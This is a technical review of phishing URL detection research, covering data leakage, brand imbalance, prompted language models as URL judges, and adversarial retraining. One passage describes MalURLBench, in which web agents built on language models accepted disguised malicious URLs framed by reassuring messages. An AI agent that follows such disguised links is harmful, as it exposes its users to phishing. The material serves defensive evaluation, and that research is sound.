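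*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* shows how easily researchers overlook campaign overlap between training and test data. It keeps all variants of an email campaign on the same side of the split, because random splitting would "inflate every metric". For URLs, it balances the labels across the split but describes no grouping by campaign. The 99.82% score comes from the URL split.

Other researchers separate the data by time. *Look Before You Leap* uses two sets of phishing pages collected about 60 days apart, because pages created around the same time may share infrastructure. Dalton and colleagues tested only on pages collected after the training pages. They also removed any test page that closely resembled a training page, because phishers who use the same kit can produce nearly identical pages months apart.

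### How phishing words fill the vocabulary

Some brands also appear in phishing feeds far more often than others. In August 2025, Dalton and colleagues found that phishers targeted a few brands much more than the rest. If `examplebank` occurs in 5,000 phishing URLs and only three legitimate ones, a model will treat the name as a sign of phishing and flag the bank's real login page.

Sabir and colleagues blame this imbalance for much of the failure they saw in their test of 41 detectors. A legitimate site's name can occur in the training data only as often as its pages do, and its paths and query values seldom recur on other sites. Phishers produce many similar URLs for the same popular brands, so their words recur often. Bag-of-words models keep the most frequent words, which in this experiment came mostly from phishing URLs. The few legitimate names kept, including Wikipedia and Geocities,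 came from sites with many pages. Geocities closed its main service in 2009, so some of the benign data was probably a decade old.

This would help explain why the models in that test flagged every genuine seed that contained `login`, and why eXpose flagged half of the 400 seeds and URLNet flagged 20%. An ordinary test contains few pages from these brands, so the problem barely affects its results.

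Lopsided training data is a plausible cause of these errors, but the evidence is mostly word clouds of that data and the pattern of errors. Word vocabulary can't be the only cause, because eXpose reads only characters and made more of these errors than URLNet, which reads both characters and words. The filters in eXpose presumably learned the character patterns of brand names from the same data. Retraining the detectors with thousands of genuine login pages would test this directly. If the false alarms disappeared without a large drop in detection, the data would be to blame.

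Sabir and colleagues suggest checking flagged URLs against a list of known legitimate brands, but note that the list would need constant updating. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* uses a list of 10,000 popular domains, which lets `google.com` through whatever the model's score. Smaller companies don't get this protection, and the developers report that their URL model tends to flag small-business banking sites whose domains contain many keywords.

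Attackers could also exploit the imbalance. A phisher could register a site, spread many URLs with an obvious pattern and wait for the feeds to collect them. Models trained on those feeds would associate phishing with that pattern, and the phisher could then use URLs without it. Sabir and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### What happens on another dataset

Training on one dataset and testing on another removes most shortcuts, because a pattern that one group created by accident is less likely to recur in another group's data. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) did this in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* with two public collections, set A with 88,647 URLs and set B with 19,431. They trained boosted decision trees on the 20 features that both sets had, mostly counts of characters such as dots and slashes.

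| Trained on | Accuracy on set A | Accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 92% | 51% |
| Set B | 59% | 93% |
| Both | 91% | 92% |

Set B is evenly split between benign and malicious URLs, so 51% is about as good as guessing. The model trained on set B scored 59% on set A, where 65% of the test URLs were benign, so labeling every URL benign would have scored higher.

The drop may overstate the weakness of lexical features. The numerical features had very similar averages in the two sets, so a model should have been able to transfer some of what it learned. But two yes-or-no features differed greatly: whether the host was a bare IP address and whether Google had indexed the URL. If one dataset used 1 for "indexed" and the other used 1 for "not indexed", a model that relied on this feature would have made systematic errors on the other set. Repeating the test without the Google feature,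 which isn't lexical, would show how much it mattered.

Training on both sets restored accuracy to above 90%, and Mia and colleagues see this as a way to get more general results. But the test URLs came from the same two sets, so the model may just have learned the peculiarities of both. A third dataset would be a better test.

A newer result looks much milder. *URL2Graph++* trained its detector on 30% of either the GramBeddings set or a Kaggle set, then tested it on the other. The detector trained on GramBeddings caught 88% of the Kaggle set's malicious URLs with 92% precision. The one trained on the Kaggle set caught 93% of the malicious URLs in GramBeddings, with an F1 of 0.89. The rival detectors had lower F1 scores in both directions, though the researchers were testing their own system.

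A detector with an F1 of 0.89 can still raise many false alarms. That score and the 93% detection rate imply a precision of about 85%. If the test kept GramBeddings' even mix of classes, the detector flagged about 17% of benign URLs. This is an estimate, since the paper's precision, recall and F1 for the other direction don't quite agree. Even a false-alarm rate several times lower would be far too high for a browser.

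Splitting by time seems to lower scores less on its own. In the Dalton data, the models still had an average precision above 98% on later pages, excluding those that resembled the training pages. But 46% of those pages were phishing, and the models also read the HTML, so the result is weak evidence of how lexical classifiers perform at realistic base rates. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test a purely lexical model on both a random split and a time split of the same URLs. The sudden rise of `.xin` between Interisle's 2024 and 2025 data suggests that the difference could be large in some years and small in others.

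The type of phishing also matters. The second detector in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* combines the URL's text with host records. It caught all 286 URLs it scored from a fresh OpenPhish feed, but only 74.7% of 150 "subtle" phishing URLs with no brand in them. The detector had not seen those 286 URLs in training, but it had trained on other recent OpenPhish URLs, so some may have come from the same campaigns. The paper treats 74.7% as the realistic lower bound, but with only 150 URLs, the true rate could be from about 67% to 81%.

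### Errors that better data can't remove

Even if researchers fixed every fault above, a lexical classifier would still make mistakes. Three claims support this, and some are stronger than others.

A URL's text doesn't determine the page it leads to, as the example of the hacked bakery site shows. Dalton and colleagues cleaned an older collection and found that 12,715 of its 27,280 pages labelled phishing had titles such as "404 Not Found". The URLs had stayed the same, but by the time a program visited them, the host had probably removed the phishing pages or the site was hiding them from the program.

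This claim is true, but it shows only that mistakes are possible. A URL's text can still be good evidence. For example, `examplebank-verify.example/account` is suspicious whatever is on the page today.

A hacked site keeps its old host name but not its old path, so hacked sites support the argument only when intruders pick neutral folder and file names. How many intruders do this is unknown. Short links support the argument better, and for known shorteners the *Hybrid* detector normally gives the URL's text only 10% of the weight in its verdict.

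Lee, Ye and colleagues (2020) also note, in *Building Robust Phishing Detection System*, that accurate phishing classifiers are vulnerable to attackers who imitate the feature values of benign sites. Some features need little imitation because phishing and legitimate URLs already have similar values. *PHISHREV+* (2026) compares the lengths of 457 phishing and 2,319 legitimate URLs. The phishing URLs averaged 63 characters and the legitimate ones 45, but a few very long phishing URLs account for much of that gap, and the medians were only 47 and 38. A rule that flags anything over 63 characters would flag 31.5% of the phishing URLs and 20.4% of the legitimate ones.

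Phishers can copy legitimate URLs only up to a point, because they can't use a brand's own registered domain unless they break into it. Otherwise they must choose between a look-alike, which a classifier may detect, and an unrelated name, which the victim may notice. An address like `riverside-dental.example/forms` gives a classifier no lexical sign of phishing, but it would be a poor choice for a text message supposedly from a bank. It could work well behind a button in an email, where many people never look at the address.

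Together, these claims extend the earlier ceiling on detection to a minimum error rate for any classifier that uses only the text. Put URLs that such a classifier can't usefully distinguish into groups. Let $P(g)$ be the share of traffic in group $g$ and $\eta(g)$ the share of that group that is malicious. The lowest possible error rate is

$$E^*=\sum_g P(g)\,\min\big(\eta(g),\,1-\eta(g)\big)$$

Suppose 10,000 URLs on small sites look like `/images/2019/page2.html`, and five of them lead to phishing pages. Calling them all benign produces five errors and flagging them all produces 9,995, so the model makes the fewest errors by missing all five. Training on a million more such URLs wouldn't help, because it would only give the model a more accurate estimate of the malicious share, which is about 1 in 2,000.

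The minimum error applies to URLs that nobody has checked, which a lexical classifier can judge only by their resemblance to other URLs. Checking URLs against a complete list of malicious ones would produce no errors, even though the list contains only text, but somebody would first have to visit the pages or receive reports about them.

The size of this minimum is unknown, and it depends on phishers' choices as well as on the model. The detector in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* caught only about 10 of 61 phishing URLs that its developers had collected as false negatives in an error analysis, even though it also had access to host records. A low rate is unsurprising because the developers chose URLs that a detector had already missed.

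### Why the text is still worth checking

A detector with an error floor can still be very useful. Le, Markopoulou and Faloutsos (2010) concluded in *PhishDef* that lexical features were "sufficient for all practical purposes" after comparing them with larger feature sets that included other kinds of evidence. They also chose some features to resist phishers' usual tricks. Their conclusion about lexical features may have depended on the data, because other signals add little when a dataset's URLs contain strong shortcuts.

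The review *Intelligent Techniques for Detecting Network Attacks* describes a random forest that used only URL features and was 99.29% accurate on 305,737 benign and 74,436 phishing URLs. The model outperformed Google Safe Browsing, the service behind several browsers' warnings. The reviewers call the test realistic, but about 1 in 5 of the URLs were phishing. If all of the roughly 2,700 errors were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 0.9%, so the model could flag benign URLs much more often than Google's service does.

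URLTran's result is better evidence because it was measured on browser traffic from the weeks after the training data, with a strict limit on false alarms. Many phishers evidently leave clues in the address, perhaps because they gain little from hiding them when victims click anyway. The check also takes little compute, since the lexical model in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline* extracts features from about 60,000 URLs a second.

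## Do large language models judge URLs more reliably?

A trained classifier learns brand names mostly from phishing URLs, but a large language model has also learned them from news stories, manuals and company websites, alongside the companies' real domains. It needs no phishing training set, since anyone can prompt it with a URL and a short instruction and get a verdict. Prompted models have handled unfamiliar collections of URLs better than trained classifiers have. But where the published figures allow a calculation, the prompted models flagged 2% to 17% of benign URLs, while a browser can tolerate only about 0.01%.

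### Brand knowledge and its gaps

*LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (Rashid, Ranaweera and colleagues, 2024) tested five models with a prompt containing one worked example, a Google Scholar address. The models had to explain their reasoning in about 40 words and end with "benign" or "phishing". One test URL was a real American Express address with `reconciliation` as the subdomain. GPT-4 Turbo matched the domain to the company and labelled the URL benign. Gemini also recognised the company but labelled the URL phishing because it judged the subdomain unusual. LLaMA 2 labelled it phishing because phishers often impersonate American Express. The trained detectors that flagged the real login pages of famous brands made a similar mistake.

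Detectors that check whether a page belongs to the brand it displays usually need a curated list of brands, as Dalton and colleagues point out. A language model has learned something like this list, but it can't have learned who registered a domain after its training data ended. Mashood and Nabeel's brand-ownership test showed that models working from memory are often wrong about earlier registrations too.

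The models have particular trouble with the URLs of small organisations. GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms were mostly URLs with an odd structure or a little-known domain. Rashid and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed the answers "potentially phishing" and "uncertain", and counted both as phishing. They dropped it because the models gave these answers for many benign URLs on lesser-known domains. Recognising a domain can also mislead a model, since some of the phishing pages that GPT-4 Turbo missed were on legitimate sites.

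Most phishing URLs contain few clues to the brand they imitate. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, asked seven models to name the brand that each of 19,131 phishing sites imitated. With only the URL, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right about 30% of the time, and the worst about 14%. With a screenshot instead, Gemini was right 94% of the time. Lim and colleagues found a brand name in 36% of phishing domains, which is close to Gemini's 30%, so most of the URLs probably lack the information needed to identify the brand. Adding the URL to the screenshot barely changed Gemini's result, but it lowered that of Llama, an open model from Meta, from 88% to 60%.

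The tokenizer causes another difficulty. Like URLTran, a language model receives a URL as numbered pieces of text, not as letters. `mailwren` and `mailwern` may split into different pieces, and the numbers don't show that the names differ only by two swapped letters. The model can detect the swap only if it has learned how each piece is spelled, whereas an edit-distance program compares the letters directly.

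### Prompted models and URLTran on the same data

Rashid and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 URLs, half of them phishing, from each of three public datasets, ISCX, EBBU and HP. *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection* (Trikilis and Rashid, 2026) tested newer models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) on balanced samples of the same size from the same datasets.

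In least-to-most prompting, the model divides a problem into smaller questions and answers them one at a time. For a URL, it writes one sub-question, answers it in 80 to 100 words and estimates the probability of phishing. The program repeats this until the estimate crosses an upper or lower threshold, and labels the URL phishing if that hasn't happened after ten rounds. For one phishing page on an Australian domain, the model estimated 35% after considering the domain, then 90% after considering the folder names in the path.

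The table shows F1 scores from both studies.

| Classifier | ISCX | EBBU | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| URLTran, trained on the same dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| URLTran, trained on one of the other two | 0.75 to 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, one example | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one example | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, least-to-most | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
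| Flag every URL | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is a calculation. When half of the URLs are phishing, flagging everything gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. URLTran scored barely higher when trained on ISCX and tested on another dataset. Prompting didn't always help. With one example, LLaMA 2 scored between 0.67 and 0.69, so it was no more useful than flagging everything.

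Trikilis and Rashid's method had an average F1 of 0.904 across all models and datasets, compared with 0.873 for the one-example prompt. They conclude that it also beats supervised training, but URLTran scored higher on every dataset when it had trained on URLs from the same source. A company that trains a classifier on its own recent traffic is somewhere between the first two rows of the table, because its training data resemble the URLs it has to judge but are always a little out of date.

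The datasets probably make the language models look more accurate than they are. HP's benign URLs come from 1,850 popular domains, and those in the other two datasets come from popular sites and top search results. A language model is likely to recognise these sites. The phishing URLs come from public feeds and date from 2022 or earlier, so some may have been in the models' training data. A test with new phishing URLs and the websites of small businesses would be harder.

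False alarms are the bigger obstacle. By Rashid and colleagues' counts, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 7.0% of the benign URLs in EBBU, 11.6% in HP and 16.6% in ISCX. The same counts imply that URLTran was right about only half of the URLs, which contradicts its F1 of 0.99. The paper's argument that GPT-4 Turbo corrects many of URLTran's errors relies on these counts, so it is unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo's own counts do agree with its F1 scores.

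Trikilis and Rashid don't report false-positive rates. With least-to-most prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash misclassified 35 to 46 URLs in each sample of 1,000. Each sample has only 500 benign URLs, too few to show whether a model meets a browser's limit on false positives.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-3-Beta on 10,000 PhiUSIIL URLs, half of them phishing. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contain only the instruction and the URL, with few-shot prompts, which add three phishing and three legitimate examples, all labelled. The paper's "recall" is the share of legitimate URLs that a model recognised as legitimate, and the last two columns are calculated from recall and accuracy.

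| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Phishing URLs caught | Legitimate URLs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | zero-shot | 87.5% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | six examples | 90.5% | 88.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | zero-shot | 87.6% | 87.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | six examples | 92.5% | 89.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok-3-Beta | zero-shot | 89.1% | 80.9% | 2.6% |
| Grok-3-Beta | six examples | 94.1% | 95.0% | 6.9% |

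Adding examples to the prompt improved every model's accuracy, though in different ways. Claude raised fewer false alarms, while Grok caught more phishing but raised over twice as many false alarms. But in a test where 10% of the URLs were phishing, a single example roughly doubled the share of legitimate URLs that GPT-4o flagged, from 9% to 17%. A deployed detector this sensitive to its prompt would be hard to predict.

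All three prompted models scored below the 99.24% reported for a small trained network on the same dataset, PhiUSIIL, but that network could learn the dataset's peculiarities during training.

Grok had the lowest false-positive rate, but even its zero-shot rate is about 260 times the limit for a browser. In two samples where 1% of the URLs were phishing, Grok caught 9 of the 10 phishing URLs in each, but flagged 35 legitimate URLs in one and 23 in the other.

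An operator can't fix this by raising the threshold, because the models output only 0 or 1. The published areas under the curve equal the accuracies to four decimal places, as expected from a detector with only two possible scores. Least-to-most prompting produces percentages, which would allow a threshold, but only 101 values are possible. If more than 1 in 10,000 benign URLs scored 100%, even a threshold of 100% would exceed the false-positive limit.

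### Squatted and disguised URLs

These benchmarks use ordinary phishing URLs. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (Welch, 2025) instead covers imitations of brand domains, including misspellings, digits in place of letters and added words. Welch fine-tuned several open models, or trained them further on examples of the task, using about 2,300 domains, some real and the rest generated by ChatGPT models. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, from 91% to 98% on a test set of just over 400 domains. Phi-4's accuracy before fine-tuning suggests that tokenization doesn't prevent the model from detecting misspellings.

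Tuning raised a model with one billion parameters from 2% to 92%, but mainly because the untuned model had failed to follow the instructions or refused the task. Welch generated the training and test imitations in similar ways, so the tuned models may partly have learned how ChatGPT writes typos. Phi-4's errors included flagging the real, hyphenated domain of Duke Energy, a US power company. The hyphen tests for trained classifiers would count this reaction to a hyphen as a success.

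*DomainLynx* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2024) tries to fill gaps in a language model's brand knowledge. It matches each new domain with the most similar of 100,000 popular ones and gives the model 100 such pairs at a time, along with legitimate domains for reference. The reference domains make the model less likely to invent an owner for a domain and help it cover less famous brands, though the 100,000 might still not include a local credit union.

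With Llama 3 70B, the system was 94.7% accurate on 1,649 squatting domains. If the set contained no legitimate domains, that figure is a detection rate and does not measure false alarms. In a month of real use, the system flagged 34,359 of 2.09 million new domains, 2.5 times as many as the baseline methods flagged. This is an improvement only if the additional domains were squatted.

The weakest results come from *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models as the decision-makers in web agents, programs that visit pages on a user's behalf. Its URLs kept the registered domains of real malicious sites but had reassuring phrases or well-known web addresses in the subdomain, path or query. A short message introduced each link, for example as an official parcel-tracking page. Although the instructions warned of possible attacks, the models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9%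 of the URLs.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest figure, which assumes an attacker who can try repeatedly. The model averaged about 14% before the researchers had another model rewrite the least successful disguises. The accompanying messages probably also influenced the verdicts, so the results don't isolate the effect of the URL.

The models accepted URLs that imitated a known website 61% of the time and those with reassuring phrases 72% of the time. This fits the idea that brand knowledge offers some protection. The models also accepted URLs with newer endings such as `.link` and `.art` more often than those with `.com`, although newer endings have a disproportionate share of phishing domains. The test used only 21 websites, so the result for an ending may depend on one or two sites.

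Kong and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 280 URLs to make a filter called URLGuard. In nine scenarios not used for training, the original model accepted about 98% of the malicious URLs and URLGuard accepted about 17%. The published test contained no benign URLs, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

No study seems to have tested prompted language models and trained lexical classifiers on the same squatted or homoglyph URLs. In the first version of their study, Sabir and colleagues found that the median trained detector missed every URL with a homoglyph. Phi-4's 98% in Welch's study is not directly comparable, because Welch's prompt described typosquatting in detail and nearly two-thirds of the test domains were imitations. The trained detectors were given no such information. Running Phi-4 on the URLs that Sabir and colleagues released, including the genuine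 seeds, would be a fair comparison.

All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise more brands.

### Speed, cost and a possible second check

Ji and Kim measured an average of 1.62 seconds per query for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.64 seconds for GPT-4.1 when the models named a brand from a screenshot and URL. Queries with just the URL might be faster, but a browser has only a few hundred milliseconds for a check, and URLTran needed 0.36 milliseconds. Least-to-most prompting can take ten queries for one URL. A smaller model on local hardware comes closer to the browser's limit. If Welch's 167 seconds for Phi-4 covers the whole test set, the model took about 0.4 seconds per domain on a single consumer graphics card.

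The prices in Ji and Kim's study were $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens for Gemini, and $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. With a 100-token prompt and a one-token answer, 10 million URLs would cost about $107 with Gemini and $2,080 with GPT-4.1. One round of least-to-most prompting, with an answer of about 130 tokens, would raise GPT-4.1's cost to about $12,400.

Both problems shrink if the language model checks only URLs that a fast classifier has already flagged. At the 2019 base rate, URLTran would flag about 1,174 of 10 million URLs, 174 of them correctly. A second model with Grok's six-example error rates would keep about 165 of the correct alarms and 69 of the false ones, so about 70% of the remaining alarms would be correct instead of 15%. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. But the benign URLs that URLTran wrongly flags are probably the ones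 that look most like phishing, and a language model would wrongly flag a larger share of those than of benign URLs in general, though how much larger is untested.

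## Does retraining on crafted URLs fix the problem?

A language model that checks only flagged URLs can remove false alarms, but it doesn't check the phishing URLs that the first classifier missed. Developers usually try to reduce those misses through adversarial training, which means crafting URLs as an attacker would, labeling them malicious and training the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. In some published tests this restored nearly all the lost performance, and in others it barely helped. The difference seems to depend mostly on how closely the test URLs resembled the crafted URLs used for training.

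### Training against the worst case

In its full form, adversarial training puts one search inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,y)}\Big[\max_{u'\in R(u)}L\big(f_\theta(u'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a training URL with label $y$, and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's score moves away from the correct label. $R(u)$ is the set of URLs that an attacker could make from $u$ and whose correct label is still $y$. The inner search finds the version of each URL that the classifier gets most wrong, and the outer search adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those versions.

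Suppose a phisher owns `examplebank-verify.example` and could use any of three paths on it. The classifier gives the three URLs a 97%, 60% and 12% probability of being phishing. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so the losses are 0.03, 0.51 and 2.12. The classifier trains on the third URL because it has the highest loss. After that update, the second URL may have the highest loss, so the inner search for the worst URL has to start again.

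Repeating that search takes a lot of computation for URLs, because a program usually has to score many candidates. With 100,000 malicious URLs, 600 candidates for each (roughly the number of one-edit misspellings of Mailwren) and ten rounds of training, it would need 600 million scores. At URLTran's speed of 0.36 milliseconds per URL, that would take 60 hours, while Maneriker and colleagues trained the classifier in about five hours.

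The formula also assumes that the altered URL keeps its original label. That is true when a phisher edits a phishing URL, but an imitation of a genuine bank's URL is malicious while the original is benign. The imitations in the URLTran and imitation-brand experiments therefore don't fit the formula and are new malicious examples.

### Adding crafted URLs once

Researchers have mostly used a procedure that takes less computation, in which they run an attack once, add the crafted URLs to the training data and retrain the classifier. Rasheed and colleagues describe the two alternating searches, but in their experiment they attacked every malicious URL, added the results to the training data, retrained their combined character and word network and ran the attack again. They did this with limits of one to six changed characters in the host name.

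Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when the defender prepares for the wrong attack in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*. They used a decision tree, which classifies a site by checking its feature values one after another. The tree used 124 features from the site and its network traffic, so it wasn't a lexical classifier, although URL length was one of them. They assumed that an attacker can collect the same public data as the defender and rebuild nearly the same model.

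The attacker had two methods for altering a site's features. One started from the malicious verdict and worked back up the decision tree, changing feature values until the site reached a benign verdict. The other compared the site with every path to a benign verdict and tried the one that required the fewest changes. The defender used one of these methods to make altered examples and trained eight more trees on them. A site counted as malicious if the original tree flagged it or if a majority of all nine trees did.

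| Experiment | Crafted examples in the test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maneriker and colleagues | same three changes, later traffic | large drop | better than the original classifier |
| Rasheed and colleagues | same attack, run again | accuracy 56% lower | accuracy less than 7% lower |
| Xu and colleagues | same method as in training | 88% to 89% missed | about 4% missed |
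| Xu and colleagues | the other method | 88% to 89% missed | 48% to 60% missed |
| Sabir and colleagues, first version | same program, new brands | 85.6% missed | 79.9% missed |

The decision tree figures are for an attacker who adapts once and a defender who uses the strongest training strategy. For Rasheed and colleagues' network, the 56% is for five changed characters, while the 7% is an average over several limits.

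### New methods and new brands

In the decision-tree experiment, the defender's trees caught nearly all altered sites when the attacker used the method they had trained against, but missed about half when the attacker used the other method. The two methods tend to change different features, so training on examples from one does little to help the trees detect the other. When the attacker adapted nine times, the trees missed 8% to 10% of sites altered by the familiar method and 27% to 70% of those altered by the unfamiliar one.

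In the first version of their study, Sabir and colleagues retrained 36 of their 41 models on imitations of the 100 most-targeted brands, then tested them on the 30,000 imitations of less-targeted sites, which the same program had crafted. Retraining lowered the evasion rate for 31 models, but the average fell by only 5.71 percentage points. The other five models got worse, including one version of URLNet whose evasion rate rose by 14.88 points. As with the original models, some of the remaining evasion could come from the type of page rather than the brand.

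Their validation results suggest that the same retraining worked well on the familiar brands. They had added about 30,000 crafted URLs to 193,386 ordinary ones. If the retrained models had still missed two-thirds of the crafted URLs, as the original models did, those misses alone would have lowered accuracy by about nine points. Instead, most models' accuracy rose slightly. If the validation data included crafted URLs, as seems likely, the models must have learned to catch most imitations of the familiar brands. The study therefore seems to contain the success that other groups report as well as the failure, which those groups do not report.

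The URLTran experiment did not test the classifier on an unfamiliar kind of change, because Maneriker and colleagues applied the same three changes to the training, validation and test data. The hyphen change always produces the same result for a given name, so if people visited `oakstreetbakery.example` during both the training and test weeks, `oak-street-bakery.example` could be in both sets. The classifier may have been able to detect the Cyrillic look-alikes just by learning that a Cyrillic letter in a Latin name means phishing.

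Maneriker and colleagues conclude that the retrained URLTran adapts to new attacks and outperforms the unprotected version. The second claim needs care because crafted phishing URLs probably far outnumbered real ones in the comparison. If every attempted change succeeded, the training data gained about 346,000 crafted phishing URLs, compared with about 52,000 real ones, and the ratio in the test set was even higher. A classifier that learned to spot the crafted URLs could produce a better curve without catching any more real phishing. Testing both versions on only the original URLs would settle this.

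Rasheed and colleagues tested retraining more fairly, because their attack searched for weaknesses in the retrained network instead of reusing old URLs. But they had attacked all the malicious URLs to build the training data, so the network had probably already been trained on altered copies of its test URLs. It had probably also been trained on URLs labelled malicious that contained many of the attack's harmless-looking replacement pieces, so a phisher who copied paths from other sites might evade it more often.

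They also trained the network against one variant of the attack, such as path replacement, and tested it against another, such as host-name edits. This only partly tests how the network handles unfamiliar attacks, because the third variant combines the other two and all three rank and replace pieces of the URL in the same way.

Cyxtera's reported success in retraining its detector against DeepPhish would be unsurprising if the new test URLs came from the same generator and hacked domains as the retraining URLs.

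### More false alarms

In the revised version of their study, Sabir and colleagues found that the retrained traditional models missed fewer imitations of the new brands but flagged more legitimate URLs. The neural networks missed about as many imitations as before and also flagged more legitimate URLs. Only the models that combined outside records with counts and ratios improved on both measures.

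Lowering the original models' thresholds would have had a similar effect without retraining. To show that the traditional models gained anything from the crafted examples, the researchers would have to compare the original and retrained versions at the same false-positive rate.

The makeup of the training data probably caused the extra false alarms. The new malicious URLs contain famous brand names, and neither version of the study describes adding genuine pages from those brands as benign examples. The original models already treated such names as signs of phishing, so more imitations would strengthen that association. A better training set would pair each crafted URL with its genuine seed URL, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart.

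False alarms also rose in the decision-tree experiment. The original tree flagged 0.14% of benign sites, while the nine trees together flagged 0.2% to 0.7% with no attack and 2.9% to 6.9% when the attacker adapted once. The increase under attack is odd, since the attacker altered only malicious sites and the verdicts on benign ones should have stayed the same. Even 0.2% is 20 times the 0.01% that a browser could tolerate.

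Sabir and colleagues also tried a defence that uses no crafted examples. They trained a logistic regression to combine the predictions of a recurrent network and the models that use outside records, a method called stacking. In cross-validation, the combined detector made no errors. It missed 32% of the imitations of the famous brands and flagged 20% of the genuine pages. One of its members, a random forest, did about as well alone, missing 31% and flagging 26%. The combined detector missed 92% of the imitations of the new brands.

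The perfect validation score was probably an artifact. If the member models had already trained on the URLs used to validate the combination, their predictions on those URLs would almost always have been correct, and the final model would have learned to rely on them too heavily.

### Generated URLs for balancing the data

Anand, Burns and their colleagues used GANs to generate extra phishing URLs for training. These can balance the classes without discarding benign URLs, but they aren't a defence against evasion, because a GAN trained on phishing URLs mostly generates typical ones. Adversarial training instead uses an inner search to look for URLs that the classifier gets wrong.

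Balancing may not improve ordinary detection much either. Suppose a dataset has one phishing URL for every 20 benign ones, and a perfect generator supplies enough new phishing URLs to make the classes equal. This multiplies every URL's odds of being phishing by 20. A score of 50% from a well-calibrated classifier trained on the balanced data then corresponds to 1 in 21, or 4.8%, on the original data. The classifier still ranks URLs in the same order, so its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't change. Giving each real phishing URL 20 times the weight in training would have the same effect without a generator.

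A real generator could still help if a classifier learns poorly from rare examples, or if the generator produces plausible combinations of names and paths that the original data lacked. It could also do harm if it garbles words, as DeepPhish did, because the classifier may learn to recognise the garbling, which few real phishing URLs contain. Researchers could test whether the generator adds anything by training one classifier on generated URLs and another on reweighted real ones, then comparing them on later phishing URLs.

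### Undoing the disguise before classification

Some changes don't require retraining because a program can undo them before the classifier scores the URL, a step called normalization. A phisher can write the path `/cure` as `/%63ur%65`, replacing two letters with their hexadecimal codes. A web server normally treats the two as the same path, so the program can decode the letters without losing information. Sorting the parameters after the question mark would similarly hide URLTran's reordering change from the classifier.

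Look-alike tables can reverse homoglyphs in the same way. If $n$ is the normalization step, then

$$n(u)=n(u')\;\Rightarrow\;f(n(u))=f(n(u'))$$

so no swap covered by the table can change the verdict. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Whether the guarantee helps depends on the seed. If a phisher changes `signin` to `s1gnin` in a URL that the classifier already flags, normalization restores the original word and the classifier flags it again. But if the phisher registers `mai1wren.example`, with a digit in place of the l, normalization turns it into `mailwren.example` and the classifier scores it exactly like the real site.

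The program therefore also has to keep the original name and check whether only the normalized one belongs to a known brand, much as PhishMatch does. This check works for any brand on the list, including brands absent from the training data, on which retraining failed.

Normalization introduces its own errors. The digit 1 can stand for an l or an i, and a table that replaces digits would turn the harmless name `studio10` into `studiolo`. Normalization also can't restore a missing letter, as in `mailwen`, or remove a hyphen without affecting legitimate names that contain one.

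Converting a look-alike host name to Punycode doesn't undo the imitation, but Sabir and colleagues left Unicode look-alikes out of their test because they assumed preprocessing would convert them to the IDN standard.

### A character-level defence from 2026

The preprint *Adversarially Robust Phishing URL Classification with Character-Level Defense and Distributional Regularization* (2026) reports much better results but has not been peer reviewed. Its benchmark has 280,000 benign and 120,000 phishing URLs, plus more than 1.5 million altered versions made with obfuscation rules, look-alike characters and gradient-based attacks. The classifier combines sliding filters with a recurrent network that reads the characters in both directions.

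The training adds a term based on the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. The points are the network's internal representations of URLs, and the term keeps the benign and phishing sets apart. In principle, a small change to a phishing URL would then be less likely to move it to the benign side.

Under strong white-box attacks, the defended network reportedly reached 91.2% accuracy and an area under the curve of 0.958, with accuracy more than 12 points above that of undefended networks. White-box attacks are a demanding test, and the gain would be substantial if it holds up. But the abstract gives no false-positive rate. If the network made errors equally often on both classes, it would flag 8.8% of benign URLs, 880 times a browser's limit. The comparison with undefended networks also doesn't separate the effect of the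 Wasserstein term from that of the crafted training data.

The abstract mentions no test on unfamiliar brands or on a crafting method left out of training. Without such a test, this could be another case of a classifier learning only the changes it was shown, so the result isn't yet a reason to expect retraining to work against new phishing.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would keep some crafting methods and some brands out of the training data. Researchers could retrain a classifier on rule-made imitations of 50 brands, then test it on four groups:

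- new URLs made by the same rules for the same brands
- URLs made by the same rules for other brands
- URLs made by another method for the same brands
- URLs made by another method for other brands

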